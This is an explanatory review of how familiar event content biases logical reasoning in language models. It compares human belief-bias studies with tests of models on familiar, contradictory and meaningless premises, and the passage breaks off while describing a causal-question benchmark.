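# How familiar events bias logical reasoning in language models

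## Logical form, event content and how tests separate them

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people often give them deduction problems, which ask what follows from stated premises. In deduction, a conclusion either follows or does not, whatever the premises are about. Language models often fail to meet this standard because they draw on what they have learned about which events usually go together, even when the question is only what follows. They tend to accept conclusions that sound right and reject ones that sound wrong. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgment a content effect, and they had documented it in people decades before anyone looked for it in a language model.

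### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can have false or even absurd premises. Plausibility is how well a single statement fits what people know about the real world.

Whether a conclusion is true does not settle whether the argument for it is valid. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) illustrates this with syllogisms, which are arguments about categories with two premises and a conclusion. If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats, provided that any canines exist. This argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. Another argument concludes that some dogs are canines because no dogs are cats and no canines are cats. All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid because the premises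 say that dogs and canines are not cats, without establishing how dogs and canines relate to each other.

Plausibility comes in degrees, but Bertolazzi and colleagues treat it as yes-or-no so that they can compare it with validity, which has no degrees. They count a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the actual world.

### The fire alarm

If a fire alarm rings, and the rule "if the fire alarm rings, people evacuate" is true, it follows that people evacuate. Inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" is called modus ponens. If the alarm rang and everybody stayed put, the rule would be false, so the premises cannot both be true if the conclusion is false.

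If the rule stays the same but the added fact is that people evacuate, it does not follow that the alarm rang, though that would be a sensible guess in daily life. A guard may have sent everyone out because of a gas leak. In that case, the rule is still true and people did evacuate, but the alarm never rang. An argument is invalid if there is even one possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. This argument has the form "if P then Q" and "Q", therefore "P", which logicians call affirming the consequent.

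P and Q can stand for anything, so the same two arguments can carry other content:

| Content | Rule and P, so Q | Rule and Q, so P |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | If the fire alarm rings, people evacuate. The alarm rings. So people evacuate. | If the fire alarm rings, people evacuate. People evacuate. So the alarm rang. |
| Contradictory | If the fire alarm rings, people fall asleep. The alarm rings. So people fall asleep. | If the fire alarm rings, people fall asleep. People fall asleep. So the alarm rang. |
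| Meaningless | If rixq occurs, zuph occurs. Rixq occurs. So zuph occurs. | If rixq occurs, zuph occurs. Zuph occurs. So rixq occurred. |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Yes | No |

Every row allows for an alternative cause, like the gas leak. People may fall asleep because it is midnight, and zuph may occur for some reason other than rixq. So the correct answer stays the same within each column, and only the words filling P and Q change. If a model does reliably better in one row than in another across many such items, the content must be responsible, because nothing else differs.

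Someone who ignored the premises and accepted whatever sounded likely would say yes to both arguments when the content is familiar, which is right for the valid argument and wrong for the invalid one. With contradictory content, the same person would say no to both, because nobody expects a fire alarm to put people to sleep or takes sleeping people as a sign that one rang. That answer is wrong for the valid argument and right for the invalid one. Familiar content therefore helps when the plausible answer is correct and hurts when it is not.

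The person just described scores 50% with familiar content and 50% with contradictory content, so comparing the two averages would not reveal the habit. To detect it, the tester has to count valid and invalid arguments separately. Bertolazzi and colleagues do this with 1,280 syllogisms, which they sort into four groups by whether the argument is valid and whether its conclusion is plausible.

In other tests, familiar content nearly always helps. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) built PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated questions that each give a short list of rules, a fact and a statement to mark true or false. In one item, the rules include that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, the fact is that Fae is a cat, and the statement is that Fae is not herbivorous. Because these rules agree with zoology, knowledge of cats leads to the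 same answer as logical deduction. Accuracy on PrOntoQA can therefore drop when the content contradicts common knowledge, so readers need to know which of the two designs produced a benchmark score.

### Events, training and shortcuts

An event here is something that happens or holds, such as "the alarm rings". An entity is a thing that takes part in an event, such as "alarm". In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) distinguish the entity "patients" from the event "patients consuming citrus", and argue that research on bias in reasoning has paid much more attention to entities than to events.

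Changing the names of things is a weaker test than changing what happens to them, because the expectation in the fire-alarm example depends on a pair of events. If "siren" replaces "fire alarm", it sounds about as likely as before that people evacuate. But the conclusion sounds wrong if "fall asleep" replaces "evacuate", even though the alarm and the people are still there.

A model picks up such expectations in pre-training, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. Developers may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for some task, such as a few hundred logic problems with answers.

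Both stages can leave a model with a spurious correlation, a link between content and answer that holds in the training data but not in general. If almost every fire-alarm argument in a training set happens to be valid, the words "fire alarm" predict the answer "yes" in that set, but this prediction is wrong for any invalid argument about a fire alarm. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on some data without using the logical structure, such as "answer yes if these events usually go together". A model can follow this rule without checking whether the second premise is P or Q. The shortcut scores well on data where familiar conclusions are mostly correct, so a high score alone cannot rule it out.

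Researchers can learn more from a model's chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. For the question about Fae, the steps lead from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous. A correct "true" could also come from memory if the model has read a great deal about cats, so Saparov and He checked the steps as well as the answer. They generated their questions from formal logic so that a program could translate each step back and check whether it followed from earlier ones. They also added distractor sentences to block ways of guessing the answer without reasoning.

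### Removing familiar content and contradicting it

Papers use different names for the three kinds of content. Gui and Ji's commonsense, anti-sense and non-sense items correspond to Saparov and He's true, false and fictional settings. Gui and Ji make anti-sense items by swapping or altering the events in commonsense ones, and non-sense items by replacing event names with random strings such as "auiow". Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, invert true comparisons to get false ones and use invented nouns for the third kind, as in "kleegs are smaller than feps".

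Meaningless content removes the help that familiar content gives. Content that contradicts world knowledge also removes it, and biases the model towards the wrong answer whenever the correct one is implausible. For example, an item from Lampinen and colleagues begins "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offers two endings, that seas are bigger than puddles or that seas are smaller than puddles. The second ending is correct because it follows from the premise, even though the first is true in the real world.

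A test with only familiar and contradictory items cannot show whether a model does worse on the contradictory ones because it has lost the help of familiar content or because the contradictory content interferes with its reasoning. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar items right and 60% of contradictory ones (the numbers are invented). If it also gets 60% of meaningless items right, it seems to have been relying on familiarity and to have little logical skill without it. If it gets 88% of them right, it can handle the logical form well enough but has trouble when the content conflicts with the correct answer. The two faults may need different remedies.

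Meaningless items are not a perfectly neutral baseline, though. Strange words may be hard to process for reasons unrelated to logic, and Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and models were slightly biased towards answering "valid" when syllogisms contained nonsense words. Changing the words can also change the task. One of the study's rules concerned plural words, so a reader had to recognise that "shoes" is a plural before applying it. Invented nouns don't allow a comparable step, so the researchers wrote nonsense rules about cards having more "bem" or less "stope", which made the inferences more direct than in the other versions.

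The researchers also asked participants to rate how believable the statements were, to confirm that the familiar items seemed more plausible than the others. They wrote new problems instead of reusing famous ones because the classic examples appear in articles and course materials online, so a model's pre-training data may have included them along with their solutions.

### Belief bias in people

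The best-known demonstration in people comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They told students to assume that everything in a short passage was true, and to say "yes" only if a given conclusion necessarily followed. One pair of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, though this is hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is plainly true, but it does not follow, because both premises would still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives a matching pair of arguments in which belief and logic agree.

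The percentages of students who accepted each kind of conclusion were:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises, but they accepted unbelievable conclusions more often when they did follow. In the other two experiments, validity increased acceptance of believable conclusions as well. In all three, believability affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than it affected acceptance of valid ones.

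Evans and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the bias. People often read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", but these premises used only "no" and "some" statements, which remain true when reversed. In the third experiment, the researchers stressed that students should answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed, but the bias persisted. The students also did not divide into logical and illogical ones. Each student in the same experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and 9 of the 16 who accepted the first also accepted the second, compared with 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

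It is less clear why belief matters more for invalid arguments. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. The materials may also have contributed, since raters had rated the believable statements near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below its middle.

The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, tests whether people can check a rule that has no familiar content. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants choose which cards they must turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, since only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 could break it. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, a paper on who can solve such puzzles, reports that five of the first 128 students to try the problem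 got it right, while 46% chose A and 4. Turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule does not require a vowel behind an even number, just as the fire-alarm rule does not require an alarm for every evacuation. People can repeat the error even after reflection. According to the magazine Nautilus, one participant told Wason that they were very unhappy with their original choice but were ready to make it again.

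People do much better with some everyday rules. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly pick beer and 16. But Lampinen and colleagues cite studies in which people did poorly even with rules that seemed plausible. They also cite one in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time.

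Syllogisms can be hard because they clash with common knowledge, as with cigarettes that are not addictive. This cannot explain the difficulty of Wason's original card task, because no one holds relevant beliefs about vowels and even numbers. Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of both tasks to people and language models and found that content shifted accuracy in the same direction for both groups, although the larger models generally did better than the people on the card task.

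## How pre-training teaches which events go together

During pre-training, a language model reads the beginning of a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability next time. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. In base 2, the penalty is 1 if the probability was 0.5 and about 4.3 if it was 0.05.

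Suppose a passage begins "The fire alarm rang, so everyone left the". Both "building" and "sandwich" would be grammatical, but "building" is far more common in such passages, so a model that favours it gets a smaller penalty. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy", which readers expect to continue with "hair" rather than "car", although cars get filthy too. Knowing what people usually do with shampoo helps a model predict the next word. The correct answer to each prediction is already in the text, so nobody has to label which events go together.

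The penalty depends only on the probability, not on how the model arrived at it. A model could favour "building" because an earlier sentence stated an evacuation rule, because alarms and evacuations often go together, or because "building" often appears near "fire". In ordinary text, all three reasons usually lead to the same word, so relying on a familiar pairing instead of the stated rule rarely increases the penalty.

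### Measuring co-occurrence

A common measure of how strongly two events go together is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often they appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(A, B) = log₂ [ P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

In a hypothetical collection of text, 1% of passages mention an evacuation, 0.2% mention a fire alarm ringing and 0.1% mention both. If the two events were unrelated, 1% × 0.2% = 0.002% of passages would mention both. The actual figure is 50 times higher, so the PMI is log₂(50), or about 5.6. Unrelated events have a PMI of 0, and events that appear together less often than chance would predict have a negative PMI.

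Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so PMI is the same for "if the alarm rings, people evacuate" and "if people evacuate, the alarm rang". The conditional probabilities differ, since half of the passages about an alarm mention an evacuation, but only a tenth of those about an evacuation mention an alarm. Still, each event makes the other 50 times as likely as usual, raising the probability of an evacuation from 0.01 to 0.5 and that of an alarm from 0.002 to 0.1. Someone who judged arguments by the strength of this association would accept affirming the consequent as readily as modus ponens. Gui and Ji, who explain the bias with a causal graph, mention another pairing, in which "get lung cancer" pushes a model's output towards "keep smoking".

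A language model can learn more than PMI because it takes word order into account and predicts later words from earlier ones. But the order in which a text mentions two events doesn't show which one implies the other. A news report may well start with the evacuation and mention the alarm only in its second paragraph. And even a conditional probability of 0.99 is weaker than a rule of the form "if P then Q", which has no exceptions.

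### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf and colleagues tested how much event knowledge models gain from predicting words. They gave five pre-trained models pairs of sentences, one plausible and one not, and counted a pair as correct if the model assigned the plausible sentence a higher probability. They scored people the same way, using average plausibility ratings instead of probabilities. In two of the three sentence sets, the sentences in each pair contained the same words in a different order, so a model had to distinguish who did what to whom.

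| Plausible event | Implausible event | Models correct (%) | People correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop bought the teacher. | 93–98 | 100 |
| The actor won the award. | The actor won the battle. | 86–93 | 99 |
| The cop is arresting the criminal. | The criminal is arresting the cop. | 79–89 | 100 |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | The boy tutored the nanny. | 74–84 | 95 |

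The models did nearly as well as people when the implausible event was impossible, as with the laptop, but did worse when it was only unlikely, as with the nanny. A PMI baseline, which added the verb's association with its subject to its association with its object, did much worse than the models. It got 66% of the impossible pairs right and performed at chance on the unlikely ones. The language models had therefore learned more than which words occur together, although such baselines also typically learn from far less text.

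Impossible events may be easier for models to recognize than unlikely ones because a verb like "buy" nearly always has a living subject in the training text. Unlikely events do appear there, since writers report what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted. Researchers call this reporting bias, and it makes the frequency of an event in text a poor guide to its frequency in the world.

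The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on its wording. People gave similar ratings to "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", and across many such pairs their ratings correlated at 0.90. The models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56.

In most earlier tests, the possible event was also the typical one, so a model could succeed by preferring whatever was typical. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated possibility from typicality by giving sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" different final words. It tested dozens of models that had only been pre-trained. They preferred "doctor" to "stamp" in 96–100% of such pairs, and "guest" to "stamp" in 68–85%. But they preferred "guest" to "medication" in only 17–43%, below the 50% expected by chance. A guest could discover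 a cure and a medication could not, but "medication" is closely related to "cure" and "disease".

Larger models had the same problem. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of models built in many sizes for research on training. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, got 61% of the pairs like "doctor" and "medication" right, and 30% of those like "guest" and "medication". The largest, with 12 billion, got 92% and 29%. Relatedness is a sensible cue in most text, since the next word usually has something to do with the topic, and more training seems to strengthen models' use of it along with their other abilities. The sentences covered only one kind of impossibility, in which lifeless things do what only living things can.

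A model may have learned the distinction even if it scores low on these tests. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the hidden states, which are lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a sentence. Their sentences described events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They subtracted one sentence's hidden state from its partner's and averaged the differences over many pairs, which gave a direction that separates, for example, probable events from impossible ones.

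In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new pairs at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. This was true even when the word that fitted the topic made the event impossible. For Gemma-2-9B, estimates based on sentence probability gave a 0.57 chance that someone could clean a cloud and a 0.62 chance that someone could clean a road. Estimates based on the directions were 0.09 and 0.94, close to the shares of people who called these events possible, 0.05 and 0.97.

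Likelihood does not fully account for human judgments of possibility either. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found that people rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, close to zero, but can still tell them apart. Lepori and colleagues followed one model through its training and found that it first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Pre-training evidently teaches finer distinctions than the output probabilities show, but the evidence that the directions encoding these distinctions influence a model's answers is still preliminary.

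### Co-occurrence and factual association

A model can also predict the right word without learning the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, give the example of models that name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names appear together so often. To study the difference between learning a fact and learning which words appear together, they taught pre-trained models invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They used fine-tuning, and the facts were about entities rather than events, but the models still learned by predicting the next token.

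One set of training texts, which Zhang and colleagues call narrative, stated each fact outright in ten wordings. The other, called referencing, never put the two names in a fact together in a plain statement. With real places, such a text might state that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. "Paris" then appears with "France" no more often than "London" or "Rome" does, so the model can only learn the fact by connecting the sentences.

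The researchers then checked two ratios. The first compares the probability of "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" with that of another city, such as "London". The second compares the probability of "Paris" after the same phrase with its probability after "The capital city of France is not". Co-occurrence alone makes the first ratio high but leaves the second near 1, because the same words go together whether or not the sentence is negated. Models fine-tuned on narrative text showed this pattern, while in models fine-tuned on referencing text, both ratios favoured the true statement.

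Accuracy on questions about the new facts, in percent, also depended on the text:

| Question | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| The same question with answer options | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
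| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Narrative text was enough for the direct question, which a model can answer by continuing a sentence almost identical to one in its training text, but it helped much less with the other questions. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, did no better. On the last type of question, which requires combining two facts, it scored 35.0% after training on narrative text and 91.2% after training on referencing text. Part of the gain on questions with answer options may come from their format, since referencing text also lists several candidates and singles one out. That would not explain the gain on the two-fact questions.

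Zhang and colleagues also located the two kinds of knowledge within the models, which process text in a stack of layers. They reset some layers to their values from before fine-tuning and repeated the tests. After a model learned from narrative text, its answers to the direct question depended mainly on the middle layers, which had no effect on the reasoning tasks. With referencing text, answers to that question depended on the lowest third of the layers, as multiple-choice answers did with either kind of text. The researchers concluded that co-occurrence is stored mostly in the middle layers and factual association in the lower ones.

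Llama 3 8B learned more from narrative text when it was fine-tuned on the text, had the upper two-thirds of its layers reset, and was then fine-tuned on the same text again. Its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple choice and from 38.8% to 51.2% on the two-step questions. Training only the lower third of the layers from the start did not help in the same way, probably because the model then stored co-occurrence in those layers. Referencing text also worked for real facts that Wikipedia had recently added. Accuracy on questions that combine several facts was 74.6% after training on referencing text, compared with 61.3% after training on ordinary statements.

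Models may learn common facts well in pre-training simply because those facts appear in so many forms, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Learning facts better would not remove the content effect. A model that has properly learned that Paris is the capital of France can reason with that fact, but it could still make mistakes on a problem with the premise that the capital is Rome.

### Attested conclusions and frequent words

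Natural language inference tasks ask whether one statement, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used these tasks to test LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, then among the largest models. They focused on inferences that hold in only one direction. For example, if one team defeated another, the two must have played each other, but they could have played without the first team winning.

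McKenna and colleagues suspected that models accept a hypothesis more readily if it is attested, meaning that it appears in some form in the training text. They could not search that text, so they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and treated the hypotheses it labeled true as attested. Then they replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. When a model had labeled the hypothesis true, it was more likely to accept the inference from a random premise, by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so not every acceptance was a mistake.

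LLaMA and PaLM had undergone only pre-training, so fine-tuning cannot have caused the effect. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this effect with a similar-looking bias, in which a model learns to guess from the hypothesis alone because of quirks in a labelled dataset.

Names seem to trigger models' memory of their training text. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is equally valid if "Helsinki" replaces "India". But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the original names with random common ones, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names it was 66.5%, so frequent mentions of a place or person in the training text appeared to make new inferences about it harder. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

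The other bias was toward accepting an inference when the premise's verb phrase was rarer in text than the hypothesis's. When the premises were random and placeholders replaced names, memory of particular statements could hardly help, but the three models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an inference if the premise's verb phrase was the rarer one.

To measure how this affects test scores, McKenna and colleagues separated questions on which a bias gives the right answer from those on which it gives the wrong one. "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube" is valid and its conclusion is well known, so memory helps a model answer correctly. "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube" has an equally well-known conclusion but is invalid, because a company can be owned without having been bought. The scores below range from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect performance.

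| Model | Memory gives right answer | Memory gives wrong answer | Frequency gives right answer | Frequency gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

The frequency effect also appears in newer models. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that four models, including Llama 3 70B, scored 8 to 14 points lower when frequency pointed to the wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one. Fine-tuning the models on inference examples widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points, mostly because they improved on the questions where frequency pointed to the right answer.

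Word frequency is often a good guide to which inferences are valid because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. Whispering to someone entails talking to them, and "talk" is the more common verb. In WordNet, a database of word meanings, Cheng and colleagues found that general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs under them. An inference from a rare verb to a common one therefore often goes from specific to general, which is usually the valid direction. But a valid inference can lead from a plausible statement to an implausible one. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that a baby could plausibly fit inside a shoebox, but a person could not. If a baby does fit, then so does a person, because every baby is a person.

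A model must know which events usually go together to be useful for most purposes, but this knowledge can cause errors when a question must be answered from particular premises. McKenna and colleagues imagine a company that gives a model its staff rulebook and lets employees ask questions about it. If the rulebook departs from common practice or does not cover the matter, the model may answer with what it learned about other companies in pre-training.

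Such an answer may look no different from one based on the rulebook. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of methods for detecting when a model relies on memory instead of the text it was given. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, existing methods scored between 0.55 and 0.60. A method that used the model's internal signals scored between 0.71 and 0.95, and leaving out everything visible in the output changed its score by less than 0.01.

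## Accuracy with familiar, contradictory and meaningless content

The early evidence on deduction comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and models syllogisms, versions of Wason's card task, and simple comparisons like the one about puddles and seas. The final version, published in 2024, covers Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2.

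The comparisons were easy enough that people and models got most of them right, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. But scores near 100% leave little room for a difference, so the researchers also measured each model's confidence, defined as the gap in log-probability between its top two answers. The models were less confident when the conclusion contradicted common knowledge, which shows that content can affect a model without changing its answers.

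Syllogisms were harder, and content mattered more. People often accept this argument: all students read, some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept the same form of argument when "are professors" replaces "write essays". On new syllogisms that Lampinen and colleagues wrote, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was correct. Their main error was to call an invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

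The models differed in how much they used logic as well as content. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 judged mostly by content. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted several invalid ones. With meaningless words, the PaLM 2 models could still distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well, whereas GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call everything valid. A model that always answers "valid" scores 50% if half the arguments are valid, so a low score on meaningless content may come from a tendency to answer "valid".

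In the card task, participants had to pick exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. Three of the models did clearly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the advantage was borderline in the other two. Human participants did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules.

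The content effect persisted when the test was run in different ways. Removing the instructions changed little, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy slightly but left the effect in place. The researchers normally corrected each answer's probability for how likely that answer was beforehand. Without this correction, several models classified every syllogism as valid, but the others still showed the effect. Larger models were more accurate but not reliably less affected by content.

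People and models also tended to fail on the same syllogisms, even among those with the same kind of content, and models were more confident on problems that people answered quickly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the resemblance. Models may copy mistakes that people make in writing, or people and models may have developed the same habit independently, because most situations people encounter, and most text models learn to predict, are believable. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, because testing that would require changing a model's training data.

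### Invented animals and skipped steps

Saparov and He could see where the reasoning went wrong because PrOntoQA lets a program check every step. Each question starts from an ontology, here a chain of three to ten categories, each belonging to the next, such as cats, carnivores and mammals. Some categories have a property, such as being warm-blooded. The program picks a starting category, states that some individual belongs to it, and asks about something that follows in one, three or five applications of modus ponens.

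Fictional ontologies use invented names such as "wumpus". False ontologies put real names in a random order, which produces rules like "All mammals are cats". For true ontologies, the program chooses from three that Saparov and He wrote by hand. They generated 400 questions for each condition, and each prompt included eight worked examples with written reasoning. They tested several versions of GPT-3, but only the most capable, text-davinci-002, did better than chance.

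That model's accuracy was only slightly lower with false ontologies than with fictional ones. It did much better with true ontologies, and its accuracy did not drop when the proofs grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He attribute this to the model's ability to skip steps. If it already knows that cats are mammals, it can go straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" without mentioning carnivores. Pre-training gave it no knowledge that would let it skip steps between made-up categories such as "zumpus" and "dumpus".

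Yet the model handled most single inferences about invented animals correctly. In the five-step fictional problems, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from the rules and the earlier steps, and 5.9% were invalid. But it completed a correct proof in only 54.5% of cases when the rules appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

Most failed proofs first went wrong at a step that was valid but led away from the answer. In one, the model had to decide whether Alex was hot. It correctly concluded that Alex was a dumpus, and one rule stated that no dumpus is hot, so it needed only one more step. Instead, it used another rule to conclude that Alex was a vumpus and kept applying rules until it ran out. It then made one up, and finally answered "True" after concluding that Alex was feisty. Such misleading steps were much rarer with true ontologies. Familiar content therefore seems to have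 helped this model more with choosing inferences than with making them.

### Family relations under other names

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on family trees of 26 people. The prompt gave the parent-child relationships, each person's sex, and rules for 28 other relations, such as aunt. The model then had to judge whether statements such as "Jonathan is aunt of Thomas" were true. Half were false, so guessing would score about 50%.

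For the meaningless version, the researchers replaced the names of relations with labels such as "r1" and "r2". For the contradictory version, they shuffled the names, so that "a female parent is a mother", for instance, became "a male brother is a sister". They also tested the familiar version without the rules. The scores below are percentages for one family tree, with worked examples and written reasoning.

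| Version | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 71.8 | 90.0 |
| Familiar, without the rules | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Meaningless | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| Contradictory | 48.9 | 73.4 |

In the familiar version, leaving out the rules made almost no difference, because both models had already learned what an aunt is. The familiar score is therefore weak evidence of whether they could apply rules from the prompt. The other two versions required them to do so, and both models did much worse. Tang and colleagues conclude that contradictory names reduced accuracy even more than meaningless ones, but this holds only for ChatGPT, which was close to chance with both. GPT-4 scored 5.8 points higher with contradictory names than with meaningless ones.

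Replacing the names of relations lowered accuracy more than replacing the names of people. In a test without worked examples or written reasoning, ChatGPT scored 69.3% on the original problems, 63.6% when labels replaced people's names and 54.5% when labels replaced the names of relations. This supports Gui and Ji's argument that research should look beyond entities.

Using real words is not enough to raise accuracy. Tang and colleagues also used ProofWriter, a set of problems with rules such as "If someone is round then they like the squirrel", which everyday knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. When ChatGPT answered directly, it scored 69.0% on the one-step problems in their original wording and 69.1% when labels replaced the nouns and adjectives. On longer problems, accuracy on the two versions differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Familiar words appear to raise accuracy when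 the model has relevant knowledge about what they describe.

### The costs of removal and contradiction

Gui and Ji used all three kinds of content in their tests of OpenAI models on PrOntoQA. Their familiar questions were the original true ones. These are the models' scores, in percent, when they answered without written reasoning or worked examples:

| Model | Familiar | Meaningless | Contradictory |
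|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.25 | 44.05 | 54.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.50 | 78.00 | 61.25 |
| GPT-4o | 85.00 | 78.25 | 67.00 |

When random strings replaced familiar names, accuracy fell by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 6.75 points for GPT-4o. With contradictory content, it fell by a further 16.75 and 11.25 points, respectively. Both models thus handled the logical form fairly well when the words were meaningless, and most of their drop in accuracy came from the conflict with common knowledge.

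The further loss of accuracy from contradiction is also more certain than the loss from random strings. If each set had 400 questions, like Saparov and He's conditions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5.5 points between two scores near 80%. GPT-4o-mini's loss from random strings is about that large, and GPT-4o's is only slightly larger. The further losses from contradiction are about two to three times that size.

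GPT-3.5 showed a different pattern. It did worst on meaningless content, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing, and scored only 1.75 points lower on contradictory content than on familiar content. It was barely above chance even on familiar questions, so it had little ability for a contradiction to disrupt. The score below 50% suggests that something in the questions made wrong answers more likely, but the averages are not enough to identify it.

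The results for the two newer models also differ from those of Saparov and He, who found little difference between false and fictional ontologies. The older model may have had so much trouble planning its proofs that a conflict with common knowledge had little effect. But the studies also used different prompts, and Saparov and He arranged real names at random instead of altering familiar questions.

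### Scores near chance on causal questions

Gui and Ji ran the same comparison on CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes a small imaginary world by listing what affects what and giving some probabilities. In one example, a husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the clock. The alarm rings with a probability of 42% if the husband does not set it and 51% if he does. The question is whether setting the alarm makes it more likely to ring, and the answer is yes.

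Some questions ask which things tend to occur together (association). Others ask what would happen if someone brought an event about (intervention) or what would have happened if things had been different (counterfactuals). The meaningless version of CLadder includes questions about whether "rixq" affects "xevu" through "zuph".

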